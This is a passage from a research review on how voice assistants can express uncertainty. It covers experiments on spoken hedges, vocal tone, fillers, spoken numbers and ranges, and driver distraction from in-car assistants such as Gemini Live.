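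| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy, but the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without AI did about as well as the best group that used it, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

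Because the hedges were random, they did not indicate which answers were wrong. Yet even when a wrong answer carried no hedge, the first-person group was more accurate than the group without hedges (44% against 33%). This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that hedges made people warier of the AI in general. An assistant that hedged mainly on its wrong answers should improve people's accuracy more.

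The experiment also gives a rough value for c, the share of users who check an answer because of a hedge. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 23% of unhedged answers and 34% of hedged ones, a difference of 11 points. With c = 0.11, the net benefit of hedging about the chicken is 1.8 × 0.11 − 0.1, or about 0.1. If a cook with greasy hands is half as likely to check as someone at a desk, the net benefit falls to about zero.

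The findings about checking may carry over least to speech, since participants had links and a browser available. The findings about wording should carry over better. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" takes about two seconds to say and comes before the answer, so even a user who acts too soon has had a chance to hear it.

### Do people ignore hedges, or trust them too much?

A hedge can fail because people ignore it. It can also backfire if they take it as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more.

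Some evidence that people discount hedges comes from research on languages other than English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied more in Japanese than in English on answers with any expression of certainty or doubt, including weak ones. Hedging is common in Japanese, and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o used mostly weak expressions when answering in that language. This fits the worry that users stop noticing "probably" if they hear it on every answer.

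To estimate the risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of such answers that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The two factors came from different sets of questions, so the product is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often people will be misled. They also note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out a hedge also affects reliance.

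The earlier figures for "possible" showed how loosely people interpret such words, and newer ratings suggest the same. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident various phrases sounded. They kept only about a quarter, because the rest fell outside the range typical of raters who had followed the instructions carefully. Carelessness must account for some of that spread, though.

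By contrast, Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges and González and colleagues' confidence figure both changed what people did. But reacting to doubt doesn't always improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores affected which recommendations people accepted, but not how good their decisions were, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In addition, Norby's listeners could reject a doubtful answer without penalty, unlike a driver who has to choose an exit.

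Evidence on whether expressing doubt raises trust is also mixed. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking it at the level of relations reduced link clicks and web searches, perhaps because people used the markings instead of checking. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that hedges did not change how trustworthy people thought the system was, and that first-person hedges made them less willing to use it. A few participants suspected that the system hedged to seem more human or to avoid blame.

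So the claim that people ignore hedges is too strong, at least for English readers who see a first-person hedge in a single session. The worry about trust has more support where a display marks doubt in fine detail, which is hard to do in speech. But speech itself may affect trust. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) reviews earlier studies in which people found speech more trustworthy than text, and one in which they rated an audio-only news site less credible than a text-only one. The tone of a hedge may matter too. Half of the participants who gave usable feedback after hearing only Norby's answers wanted the voice to change with its certainty.

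Users also have good reason not to rely on hedges alone. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested language models and found that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure cut its average calibration error on hard factual questions from 48 points to 34, though its wording still matched its accuracy poorly.

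### Naming sources and limits

An assistant can also name its source and describe what might be wrong with the answer. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) asked 160 online workers to rate ten answers each. Most workers also saw a source, a confidence score and, where relevant, a note on the answer's limits. The researchers deliberately made some of these additions misleading by attaching a source that didn't support the answer, reversing the confidence score, or warning of an irrelevant problem, such as outdated information when the real problem was that the topic was controversial.

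Workers found answers with spoiled additions less useful, and they noticed when the confidence score seemed wrong but not that the warnings were irrelevant. This is discouraging for spoken caveats, because a listener has even less chance to compare a warning with the answer. Showing the confidence and limits as text or as graphics made little difference, but both versions were on a screen, so that result is not evidence about speech.

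Ratings are also weak evidence about behaviour. At least 80% of participants in every group that received Norby's confidence figure called the responses helpful. That share differed little between the spoken versions, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% across them.

Access to sources does not by itself protect users. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can increase trust when the support is weak. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people kept relying on a chatbot even though they could search the web, and a warm conversational style indirectly led them to agree more with its wrong answers.

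### Leaving out doubtful content

Another approach is to leave out what the assistant doubts. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this with 148 fellow IBM employees. Participants read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. Depending on the group, the researchers left the biography unchanged, highlighted the doubtful facts, highlighted the reliable ones, removed the doubtful ones, or made them vaguer. In the vague version, a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move to another country in the 1950s.

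People judged 90% of statements correctly with the vague version and 86% with the shortened version, which left out the doubtful facts, compared with 66% when those facts were highlighted. They scored 78% with the unchanged biography, which was not significantly different from the other three scores. Both the vague and the shortened versions made people trust the AI more, and neither significantly reduced how complete they thought the biography was.

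This approach suits speech because it needs no screen and can shorten the answer. But Do and Geyer used human judgements of which facts were wrong, and a real assistant would hide some true facts and leave in some false ones. Users would have no warning about the remaining errors and might trust them. Readers of the shortened version also saw a mark wherever text was missing. Without a spoken equivalent, listeners may not know that anything was left out.

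Vagueness also fails when the user needs the detail. A cook doesn't need to know what year a chef moved to Paris, but "cook it until it's hot enough" is little help. A driver can't act on "one of the next few exits". The assistant then has to either give the detail with a hedge, defer, or decline.

If the assistant declines to answer, giving a reason may help. *Learning from AVA* (2026) studied an assistant for policy and development research that says when its evidence is insufficient, briefly explains why, and suggests where to look next. Users mostly preferred this to speculation in high-stakes work, although some saw it as a limitation of the system. These users were professionals working on documents who could follow the suggestion straight away. A busy cook who heard only "I don't know" would have much less to go on.

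### Clarifying questions can lower the user's guard

In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that asking users questions affects how carefully they check what follows. The earlier formula for when to ask a question assumes it has no such effect. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. In one group the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, and in the other it answered straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement that the person could see on the screen.

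People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They also accepted more of the sound ones (76% versus 61%), so the gap between sound and faulty recommendations hardly changed. Answering questions seems to have made people more likely to accept recommendations in general, without making them much worse at telling good ones from bad.

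Where the fault lay made a clearer difference. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the fault concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, then recommend one that suited that preference but would arrive in two weeks when the user needed it within one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have considered the topic settled once they had discussed it, or may have looked less closely at a paragraph that reflected their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

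A confirmation question such as "Is the jar unopened?" is narrower and may not have the same effect. If it does, a cook who says yes could listen less critically to the storage advice that follows. Speech would also make the lock's late delivery harder to catch. The recommendations were about 200 words, or 80 seconds of speech, and a listener would have to remember the one-week deadline until the delivery time came up. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer they have asked the user about. This would suit voice products because it doesn't require the listener's attention.

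## Listening experiments on tone, pauses and spoken numbers

A voice assistant can also express doubt through its tone. For this to help, listeners have to notice the change, take it as doubt about the answer, and decide differently because of it. Researchers have good evidence that listeners hear doubt in a voice, but much less evidence that hearing it changes their decisions.

### What makes a speaker sound unsure

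In a typical experiment, people answer trivia questions aloud and rate how sure they are, or actors read sentences in a confident or doubtful voice. Listeners then judge how sure each speaker sounds. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reviews these studies, which mostly agree. Confident speakers talk faster and louder, pause less, and let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence, while unsure speakers often end on a rise, as if asking a question. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) adds that unsure speakers wait longer before speaking and vary their pitch more. Some studies find that confident speakers have a lower average pitch, and others find a higher one.

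Fillers such as "uh" and "um" also suggest doubt. Brennan and Williams (1995) found that fillers and tone affect listeners' judgments of how certain a speaker is. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023) takes an example from their paper in which someone asks to borrow a book and the owner answers, "Um… all right." The owner gives permission, but the "um" suggests reluctance.

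*Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) used randomly altered speech instead of actors, who may perform a stereotype of doubt. A computer randomly changed the pitch, loudness and speed of made-up words, and 20 French speakers listened to 880 pairs of them. They chose which word in each pair sounded more certain and, in a session a week apart, which sounded more dishonest. The researchers compared the chosen and rejected words and found that words sounded doubtful when they were slow, started quietly and rose in pitch. Average pitch made no clear difference.

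Listeners associated almost the same vocal pattern with dishonesty as with uncertainty, so an assistant that candidly sounds unsure may seem to be lying. But the interpretation depended on what listeners were told about the recordings. When told that the speakers were answering a task of varying difficulty, 17 of 20 new listeners heard the doubtful versions as less certain. Another 20 were told that the speakers might be bluffing at poker. Eight of them took the doubtful tone as a sign of lying, seven took the confident tone that way, and five showed no clear preference. A user who trusts an assistant's motives will therefore probably hear a doubtful tone as uncertainty, while one who suspects the assistant of pushing a product may hear it as evasion.

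### How sure people feel and how sure they sound

Tone is a fairly poor guide to what a speaker believes. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, asked 20 adults to complete sentences that were about public transport in Boston or contained difficult vocabulary. For example, speakers saw "Take the red line to ___", then had to choose quickly between two stations and read the whole sentence aloud. The speakers rated their own certainty from 1 to 5, and five listeners rated how certain the speakers sounded.

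Across 600 recordings, listeners' ratings of the speaker's certainty had a correlation of 0.42 with the speaker's own ratings (1 would be a perfect correlation). Listeners overestimated the speaker's certainty by more than a point in 41% of recordings and underestimated it by that much in only 8%. Some speakers sounded fluent and confident even when they were guessing. Reading aloud may have hidden some of their doubt, but voice assistants that generate text and then convert it to speech also read out finished sentences.

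In *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026) had 40 students learn Lithuanian words and say the English translations aloud. Pitch and speed mainly tracked how confident the students felt, whereas loudness was more closely tied to whether they were right. People may therefore reveal something about their accuracy without meaning to. A speech synthesiser that receives only text will read out a wrong cooking temperature as firmly as a right one unless developers connect its tone to an estimate of accuracy.

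### Giving a synthetic voice doubts

Synthetic voices can sound unsure in much the same ways as people. Wollermann, Lasarcyk and colleagues (2013) added delays, fillers and rising endings to a machine's spoken answers. A delay and a filler together sounded more uncertain than either alone, and a rising ending had more effect than a delay. They found no correlation between how uncertain and how natural an answer sounded, so a voice can express doubt without sounding artificial.

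In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) synthesised eight sentences beginning "I think", each with three pitches, three speeds and three treatments of "uh" (none, at the start, or in the middle). Thirty-four listeners rated the resulting 216 clips from very hesitant to very confident. "Uh" had the largest effect, making the voice sound more hesitant, especially in the middle of a sentence, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version". Faster speech and lower pitch made the voice sound more confident, but had smaller effects.

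The pitch result seems to conflict with Goupil and colleagues' finding that average pitch doesn't matter, possibly because the synthesiser raised the average partly by raising the ends of sentences, which Kirkland and colleagues did not control. The speeds ranged only from about 3.2 to 3.8 syllables a second, so a more noticeable slowdown might have had a larger effect.

Hesitation can also make listeners think less of a speaker overall. Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023), in *Pardon my disfluency*, played 20 listeners short talks in a synthetic voice, with different numbers of repeated words and with or without "um". Talks with "um" sounded less confident, and listeners were less willing to rely on the speaker to teach them something. More repetitions lowered ratings of competence. An assistant that hesitates over one doubtful fact might therefore make users think less of its other answers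 too.

In a second experiment, half of the 32 participants heard the voice apologise for being nervous. Without the apology, average competence ratings fell from 5.7 out of 7 for a fluent talk to 3.4 for the one with the most disruptive repetitions. With the apology, the ratings were 5.1 and 4.8. An assistant shouldn't claim to be nervous, but a true explanation, such as "I couldn't find a recent source", might also keep users from doubting its general competence.

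### Deciding whether to salt a road

In two 2024 papers, Stokes and colleagues asked people to make decisions based on uncertain forecasts, whereas those earlier experiments measured how a voice sounded. Participants ran a road maintenance company and decided on each of 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost 1,000 dollars from a fictional budget, and not salting cost 3,000 if the road froze. Salting is the better choice when the chance of freezing is more than 1,000/3,000, or about 33%. At a 50% chance, for instance, not salting loses 1,500 dollars on average. Participants earned a real bonus of five cents for every 1,000 dollars left at the end.

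The forecast came as speech, text or a chart. The spoken and written versions gave the most likely low temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, the full range, and whether the temperature was more likely to be at the warmer or cooler end. They did not state the chance of freezing, so participants had to infer it.

| People analysed | Risky choices after speech | Confidence in own choices | Trust in the forecast |
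|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | More than after charts | Lower after text than after charts | Highest for speech |
| 396 | No clear difference | Lower after text than after speech | Higher for speech than for charts |
| 218 | More than after text or charts | Lower after text than after speech | No clear difference |

The 396-person experiment provides the most direct evidence about tone. Stokes and colleagues made five versions of the spoken forecast. The plainest had definite wording and an ordinary voice. Others added vague wording ("might be around"), pauses before the numbers, and slower, slightly lower speech on important words. The vaguest also had a rise in pitch, like a question, which people in pilot tests had ranked as the clearest vocal sign of vagueness. The five versions led to no measurable differences in decisions, confidence or trust.

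Despite this discouraging result, a doubtful tone may still be useful. The forecast's figures already described the uncertainty, so participants who ignored the tone and used the figures were right to do so. An assistant that slowed down only when it was likely to be wrong would give listeners new information, and they might learn to use it.

*Voicing Uncertainty* reports the 218-person experiment, which tested whether the type of voice mattered. Participants saw an ordinary chart, or a chart without its temperature axis, accompanied by text or one of six synthetic voices, three women's and three men's. Every voice paused for 0.2 seconds, read numbers at 70% of normal speed and words such as "could potentially" at 65%, and lowered its pitch by 5% on both. Because all six voices did this, we can't tell from the experiment whether the doubtful delivery helped.

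People who heard the forecast made risky choices more often, leaving the road unsalted when the chance of freezing was above 33%. They also salted unnecessarily more often than expected. The average temperature at which people switched from salting to not salting did not differ significantly between formats. This looks to me more like people losing track of the figures than a taste for risk. Only 12 people wrote the numbers down, and in 69% of trials, listeners played the 30-second forecast only once.

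Listeners made worse choices than people who read the same words, but were slightly more confident in them. On average, listeners put the chance that they had chosen correctly at 85.5%, compared with 82.4% for readers. The gender, pitch and speed of the voice had no effect on decision quality, though higher-pitched voices made people slightly more confident. In a smaller follow-up with 90 people, Indian and Kenyan accents tended to receive lower trust ratings than American and British ones, but the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

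The two papers' results on trust differ. In the 109-person experiment, people rated speech 9 to 17% higher than text. In the later one, speech averaged 6.7 out of 10 and text 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The missing axis, which some participants disliked, may have lowered the ratings. In both papers, "trust" was an average of how clear, accurate and useful people found the forecast, which is quite different from willingness to act on it.

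The finding about risky choices needs another replication. It didn't appear in the 396-person experiment, and the two papers report the same chi-square statistic (30.1) for different groups of people. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Should an assistant sound unsure?

The best argument for a doubtful tone is that it is brief. At 150 words a minute, an average word lasts about 0.4 seconds, or 0.6 when slowed to 65% speed. Saying "probably" doubtfully, at the slower speed and with a 0.2-second pause, therefore adds about 0.4 seconds, while "I'm not sure, but" takes about two. Using tone would therefore reduce h, the attention a hedge takes up, although a listener may still spend effort working out what the tone means.

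Goupil and colleagues note that a tone meant to be neutral can sound confident to listeners, and Stokes and colleagues cite research in which faster speech was more persuasive. So a developer who speeds up the voice to save time may also make wrong answers more convincing.

In another of Goupil and colleagues' experiments, 40 people remembered made-up words slightly better when they heard them in a doubtful or dishonest-sounding voice. If the effect carries over to real sentences, slowing down for a caveat could help a cook remember it. But the researchers suggest that the unusual tone attracts attention automatically, which could distract a driver.

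The main objection is that tone is ambiguous. *Umm... With Transformers?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that fillers are most reliably linked to uncertainty or stress. But *Listener and reader perceptions of um and uh* found that people also associate "um" with politeness and thoughtfulness. A rising ending can also signal politeness or a request for confirmation. If an assistant says "An unopened jar is fine?" with rising pitch, the cook may think it is checking what kind of jar they have.

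Pauses are especially ambiguous because voice assistants also pause for technical reasons. Dinkar and colleagues describe a robot that used fillers to cover the delay while it prepared a reply. A user who hears a pause or filler can't tell whether the answer is uncertain or the connection is slow.

Differences between languages add to the ambiguity. English speakers mostly hesitate with "uh" and Spanish speakers with "eh", so a filler that sounds natural in one language may sound foreign in another. Slower speech and rising pitch seem to be interpreted more consistently, as English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French judged Goupil and colleagues' recordings much as French speakers did. The researchers leave open whether this holds for native speakers of tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words, or of languages and dialects where ordinary statements often rise. Some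 English accents also have these rises, so a voice with a regional accent could constantly sound unsure to people from elsewhere.

Noise and hearing loss make tone even less reliable. A quiet start to a word is one sign of doubt, but an extractor fan or road noise can drown it out, and perhaps the whole word too. Cochlear implants convey pitch poorly, so their users may miss a rise in pitch that other listeners find obvious. Listeners can also miss a spoken "probably", but they don't have to interpret pitch to understand it.

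Some people also object that a hesitant machine fakes a human state. A person who says "uh" is often searching for a word, but a synthesiser reading a finished sentence is not. Dinkar and colleagues point to Google Duplex, a 2018 system that used fillers and self-corrections in phone calls and led people to believe they were talking to a human. Synthetic voices have become very hard to identify. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners classified human and AI voices correctly only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and were often confident in their answers.

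Dinkar and colleagues, however, suggest that fillers may still be worthwhile when safety is at stake, as in "uh.. I'm not an expert here but...". The disagreement is partly about what a doubtful tone conveys. If the tone is based on a well-calibrated estimate, it gives the user accurate information about the answer, even though no one is hesitating. But in that example, "I'm not an expert here" already expresses the doubt, and the "uh" mainly makes the speaker seem human. An assistant could say "probably" more slowly, with much the same practical benefit, without pretending to search for a word.

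On balance, developers should use tone to reinforce a spoken hedge rather than rely on tone alone to convey doubt. They should also save rising endings for questions.

### Controlling the tone

Stokes and colleagues controlled the voice with markup, which lets a developer tell the synthesiser to pause or to slow down particular words. In a chain, a program could find "probably" in the text and slow it automatically. Newer speech models also accept instructions in plain language, but may not follow them precisely. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) gave such instructions to Qwen3-TTS, an openly available model. "Slow" clips averaged 3.6 seconds and "fast" ones 2.2. But "soft" clips were on average less than 3 decibels quieter than "loud" ones, and asking for flat or lively pitch made only a small difference. Individual clips also varied widely, so a developer couldn't rely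 on any one sentence sounding as requested.

The model also has to sound doubtful at the right times. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes prompts that tell a language model to match its wording to its confidence, and one of them allows fillers such as "uh" only when they reflect real uncertainty. These prompts shape only the text, so developers still have to listen to the audio to check that the tone matches the words.

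### Numbers, words and ranges

Stating doubt in words or figures avoids most of the ambiguity of tone. A calibrated percentage clearly helped Norby's listeners, but González and colleagues did not compare it with a spoken "probably". Stokes and colleagues included figures in all their spoken forecasts. Neither team's results therefore show whether numbers or words work better when spoken.

Stokes and colleagues report that, in written experiments, people who read hedge words make more cautious decisions than people who read numerical probabilities. That caution might suit the question about chicken, where a mistake is serious, but people could waste a lot of food if the assistant hedged about every jar.

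Words such as "probably" also help only if the model chooses them well. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered that looking into sunlight can bring on a sneeze, but hedged so much that a confidence score based on its wording was low. When the researchers sampled several answers, the model consistently gave the right one, so a score based on agreement was high. Developers could use this agreement to choose between "probably" and a plain statement, though generating the extra answers takes time or computing power.

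Listeners can mishear both numbers and words. "Fifteen percent" sounds a lot like "fifty percent", and a listener who misses the first syllable of "unlikely" hears "likely". "About one in seven" and "probably not" are harder to mishear over road noise.

A range is useful when the answer is a quantity, but the listener has to remember two numbers and work out what they mean for the decision. Suppose the salt forecast gives a 50% chance of a low between 32 and 34°F, with the remaining chance split evenly above and below. The chance of a low under 32°F is then 25%, which is below the 33% threshold for salting, so the company should not salt the road. A listener has to do that calculation while hearing the next range. "There's a one in four chance of freezing" takes about three seconds to say and can be compared directly with the threshold.

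The user's threshold is often unknown, but it may be clear which end of the range matters. If a drive to the airport takes 30 to 50 minutes, "allow 50 minutes" is easier to remember than the full range and protects a driver who must catch a flight. Someone only picking up a friend may prefer "about 40", and can ask how much it varies.

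## Driving experiments on attention, timing and length

A driver who hears "allow 50 minutes" has no range to remember, but still has to listen while steering. In the earlier comparison of a hedge with a plain answer, h stood for the burden of that listening. Driving researchers have the best evidence on the size of h because they have measured drivers' attention in detail. But none of the driving experiments described here varied whether the assistant's answer was right or how sure it sounded, so they can help estimate h but can't show whether drivers heed a hedge.

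### How researchers measure distraction

Researchers use cameras or eye-tracking glasses to record where drivers look, and report the average length of a glance away from the road and the total time with eyes off the road during a task. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and an alliance of carmakers both set two seconds as the longest acceptable glance. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in that time. For the total time during a task, NHTSA allows 12 seconds and the alliance 20. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that research has not directly linked total time to crash risk. The total also grows with the length of the task, so a long conversation can exceed the limit even if every glance is brief.

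A driver can look straight ahead and still fail to notice a child stepping off the kerb. Researchers use the detection response task (DRT) to measure cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes away from other tasks. In Monk and colleagues' version, a small device on the driver's collarbone vibrates for a second, and the driver presses a switch strapped to a finger. The next vibration starts two to four seconds after the last one ends. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration starts. Drivers under load respond more slowly and miss more signals. Researchers have to look at both response times and misses because people can trade speed for accuracy.

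Researchers usually measure lane keeping by the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, which is how much the car wanders. Wandering can be a sign of distraction, but a driver who steers steadily may still miss a hazard.

Researchers cannot tell from any of these measures whether the driver understood the assistant. A driver could keep every glance short, respond to every vibration, hold the lane perfectly and still take the wrong exit because the assistant named that exit.

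### Gemini Live on public roads

Monk and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Live in ordinary traffic in Bowie, Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers to reach a target of 24, and excluded six for reasons such as driving ability and equipment failure. The drivers were 18 to 60 years old and already used a voice assistant at least three times a week. They followed a route with little traffic, no motorways and speed limits of at most 45 miles an hour.

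Each driver did five tasks. The easiest was to follow a map on the car's screen with the spoken directions turned off. The map stayed on the screen during the other tasks too. In one, drivers chatted with an experimenter on hands-free calls of about a minute and a half. In another two, they talked to Gemini Live on topics of their choice, asking for a single response in one task and holding a conversation of at least two exchanges in the other. In the hardest task, operation span (OSPAN), they judged sums such as "6/3 + 1 = 3" true or false while memorising a word after each one.

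| Task | Approximate length | Missed DRT signals | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 5 min | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free call | 1.5 min | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini Live, one response | 35 s | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini Live, conversation | 2 min | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Memory task | 6 min | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

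Talking to Gemini Live took about as much attention as a phone call and clearly more than following the map. Drivers' response times rose from 0.89 seconds with the map to 0.99 in the Gemini conversations and 1.03 in the memory task. The demand on attention did not increase over a conversation, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes.

The paper ranks both uses of Gemini Live as less demanding than the memory task, but the evidence is weaker than that ranking suggests. Drivers missed significantly fewer signals in the longer conversations than in the memory task, but for single responses neither the miss rate nor the response time differed significantly. Monk and colleagues also acknowledge that the DRT separates easy tasks from very hard ones better than it separates tasks in the middle, so the study could have missed a real difference between Gemini Live and a phone call. Drivers missed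 more than a quarter of the signals even when they had only the map to follow, so that condition is a poor measure of undistracted driving.

Glances averaged far less than two seconds in every task. The totals are harder to compare because the tasks differed greatly in length. Drivers looked at the screen for about 16% of the time when they asked for a single response, compared with about 6% when they had only the map. They had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live, which probably explains much of the difference. In the single-response task, they watched the road for an average of 3.9 seconds between glances at the screen, less than the six seconds that Monk and colleagues cite as enough to rebuild awareness of traffic. The average was above six seconds in every other task. So an assistant that gives a very short answer and makes the driver open it again for the caveat could take the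 driver's eyes off the road more than a slightly longer answer would.

The DRT results also allow a rough estimate of how many more signals drivers would miss because of extra speech. Using Gemini Live raised the share of missed signals by about 15 percentage points, and a signal came about every four seconds. Two-second hedges would therefore cause about one extra missed signal for every 13 hedges. The 15 seconds of spoken evidence that helped Norby's listeners would cause about one for every two answers. These figures average over speaking, listening and waiting, and a driver who misses a vibration would not necessarily miss a pedestrian. Still, they suggest that a short hedge takes little of the driver's attention and that a quoted source takes several times as much.

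Google had a stake in the study's outcome. The testing firm Exponent says Google engaged it to evaluate how Gemini Live affects drivers. Google also paid for the study, helped conceive it and helped decide to submit it for publication, and two of the paper's five authors work there. Google's involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the paper's conclusion that they support "safe deployment" depends on the claim that hands-free calls are low-risk.

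### Why experiments and crash data disagree

That claim is disputed. Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah have studied distraction for over two decades, in part through reports for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. One of their 2016 papers is titled *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*. Monk and colleagues, reviewing this work, write that voice systems reduce the need to look away but can add cognitive load, which can make drivers worse at detecting hazards. The Utah group also found that hands-free calls were more demanding than simple tasks but much less demanding than the OSPAN task, which they used as a benchmark. So the two groups roughly agree on how demanding conversation is but disagree on what that means for safety.

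Other laboratory work supports the Utah group's concern. In a 2018 review of experiments, Caird and colleagues found that talking on a phone or to a passenger made drivers react more slowly to hazards and miss more of what they were supposed to detect.

Naturalistic studies have produced different results. Researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars and compare what drivers were doing before crashes and near-crashes with what they do the rest of the time. According to Monk and colleagues, several large studies of this kind found no increase in risk from hands-free conversation, though handling a phone did raise it.

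Both sets of results can be right. In an experiment, the researcher decides when the driver has to talk. In everyday driving, drivers can wait for a quiet stretch of road, slow down, leave a longer gap or stop talking at a junction. Conversation may also keep a tired driver alert. But naturalistic studies don't assign people to talk at random, so if drivers mostly talk when the road is easy, the data will make talking look safer than it would be at a busy junction.

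The crash data are mostly about conversations with people. Callers are usually not the driver's source of directions, and the studies didn't look for crashes that began with bad advice. Drivers also protect themselves partly by pausing the conversation, which works less well if an assistant keeps talking or drops its caveat when the driver interrupts.

In driving experiments, speaking interferes with driving more than listening does, although listening also interferes. A confirmation question such as "Did you mean the airport in Newark?" requires the driver to compose a reply, so it probably takes more attention than a hedge of the same length.

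### Easy chat and mental arithmetic

The difficulty of a conversation seems to matter more than whether the driver is having one. Fredriksson, Yaici and colleagues (2026), in *Vanishing point of attention*, had ten students drive in a simulator in silence and then while answering three kinds of questions. The easy questions were about facts such as their address, the middle ones tested their memory, for instance of a speed limit they had passed, and the hard ones required mental arithmetic and logic. Collisions rose from none in silence to 2.3 per drive of about ten minutes with the hard questions. Between the same two conditions, the share of DRT signals that the students noticed fell from 93.1% to 59.8%, and their response time rose from 318 to 511 milliseconds.

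Fredriksson and colleagues interpret the steep rise in collisions as a threshold beyond which driving collapses, but ten people and four levels of difficulty are too few to establish one. The hard questions were also much harder than anything people normally ask in a car. The result is more useful as a warning about answers that leave the driver with reasoning to do. A driver who hears "There's a 60% chance the car park is full, but the other one closes at six" has to do a small calculation. The assistant could do that calculation itself and express the same doubt by saying "Use the station car park, it's the safer bet."

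In another simulator study, *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), 40 people drove with no assistant, with a scripted one, and with one based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. They drove better with the ChatGPT assistant, varying their acceleration and lane position less than in the other two conditions. They also rated it as more competent than the scripted assistant and trusted it more on an emotional level.

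The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bond and colleagues' drivers talked about whatever they liked, including requests for entertainment, whereas Fredriksson and colleagues' students had to solve problems on demand. Steadier driving also doesn't necessarily mean that drivers notice more. The higher ratings for competence and trust would have a drawback in an assistant that is sometimes wrong, since drivers who like it may question it less.

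### Progress updates or silence

Assistants increasingly carry out requests with several steps, which can take most of a minute. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested what an in-car assistant should say while it works. In the longer of two tasks, 45 participants asked for a route to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10%. One version of the assistant clicked, showed "I am planning…" on a screen, and said nothing for 33 seconds before giving a full answer. The other spoke about every five seconds ("I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts") and ended with a summary. Both versions finished after 45 seconds in this task and after 26 seconds in the shorter one.

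Participants preferred the updates on every overall measure. Each effect size below is the average difference between the two versions divided by how much that difference varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Rating | Effect of spoken updates |
|---|---|
| Perceived speed | +1.01 |
| User experience | +0.54 |
| Trust | +0.38 |
| Task load | −0.26 |

For the long task, ratings of the assistant's speed rose from 3.6 to 5.0 out of 7, although it was no faster. The researchers had expected the updates to increase task load, but task load fell, mainly because frustration decreased. Mental demand did not differ significantly.

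This study does not show that updates are safe in traffic. Participants sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and corrected a drifting lane position by clicking a mouse. The study collected only ratings, and did not use a detection response task (DRT) or analyze lane keeping. Participants did not find the driving condition significantly more demanding than sitting still (p = 0.053), so the steering task may have been too easy to show any harm. The updates also appeared on a screen, so the study is a poor test of a voice-only setting. Three of the six authors work at BMW, and all the participants came from a single car company.

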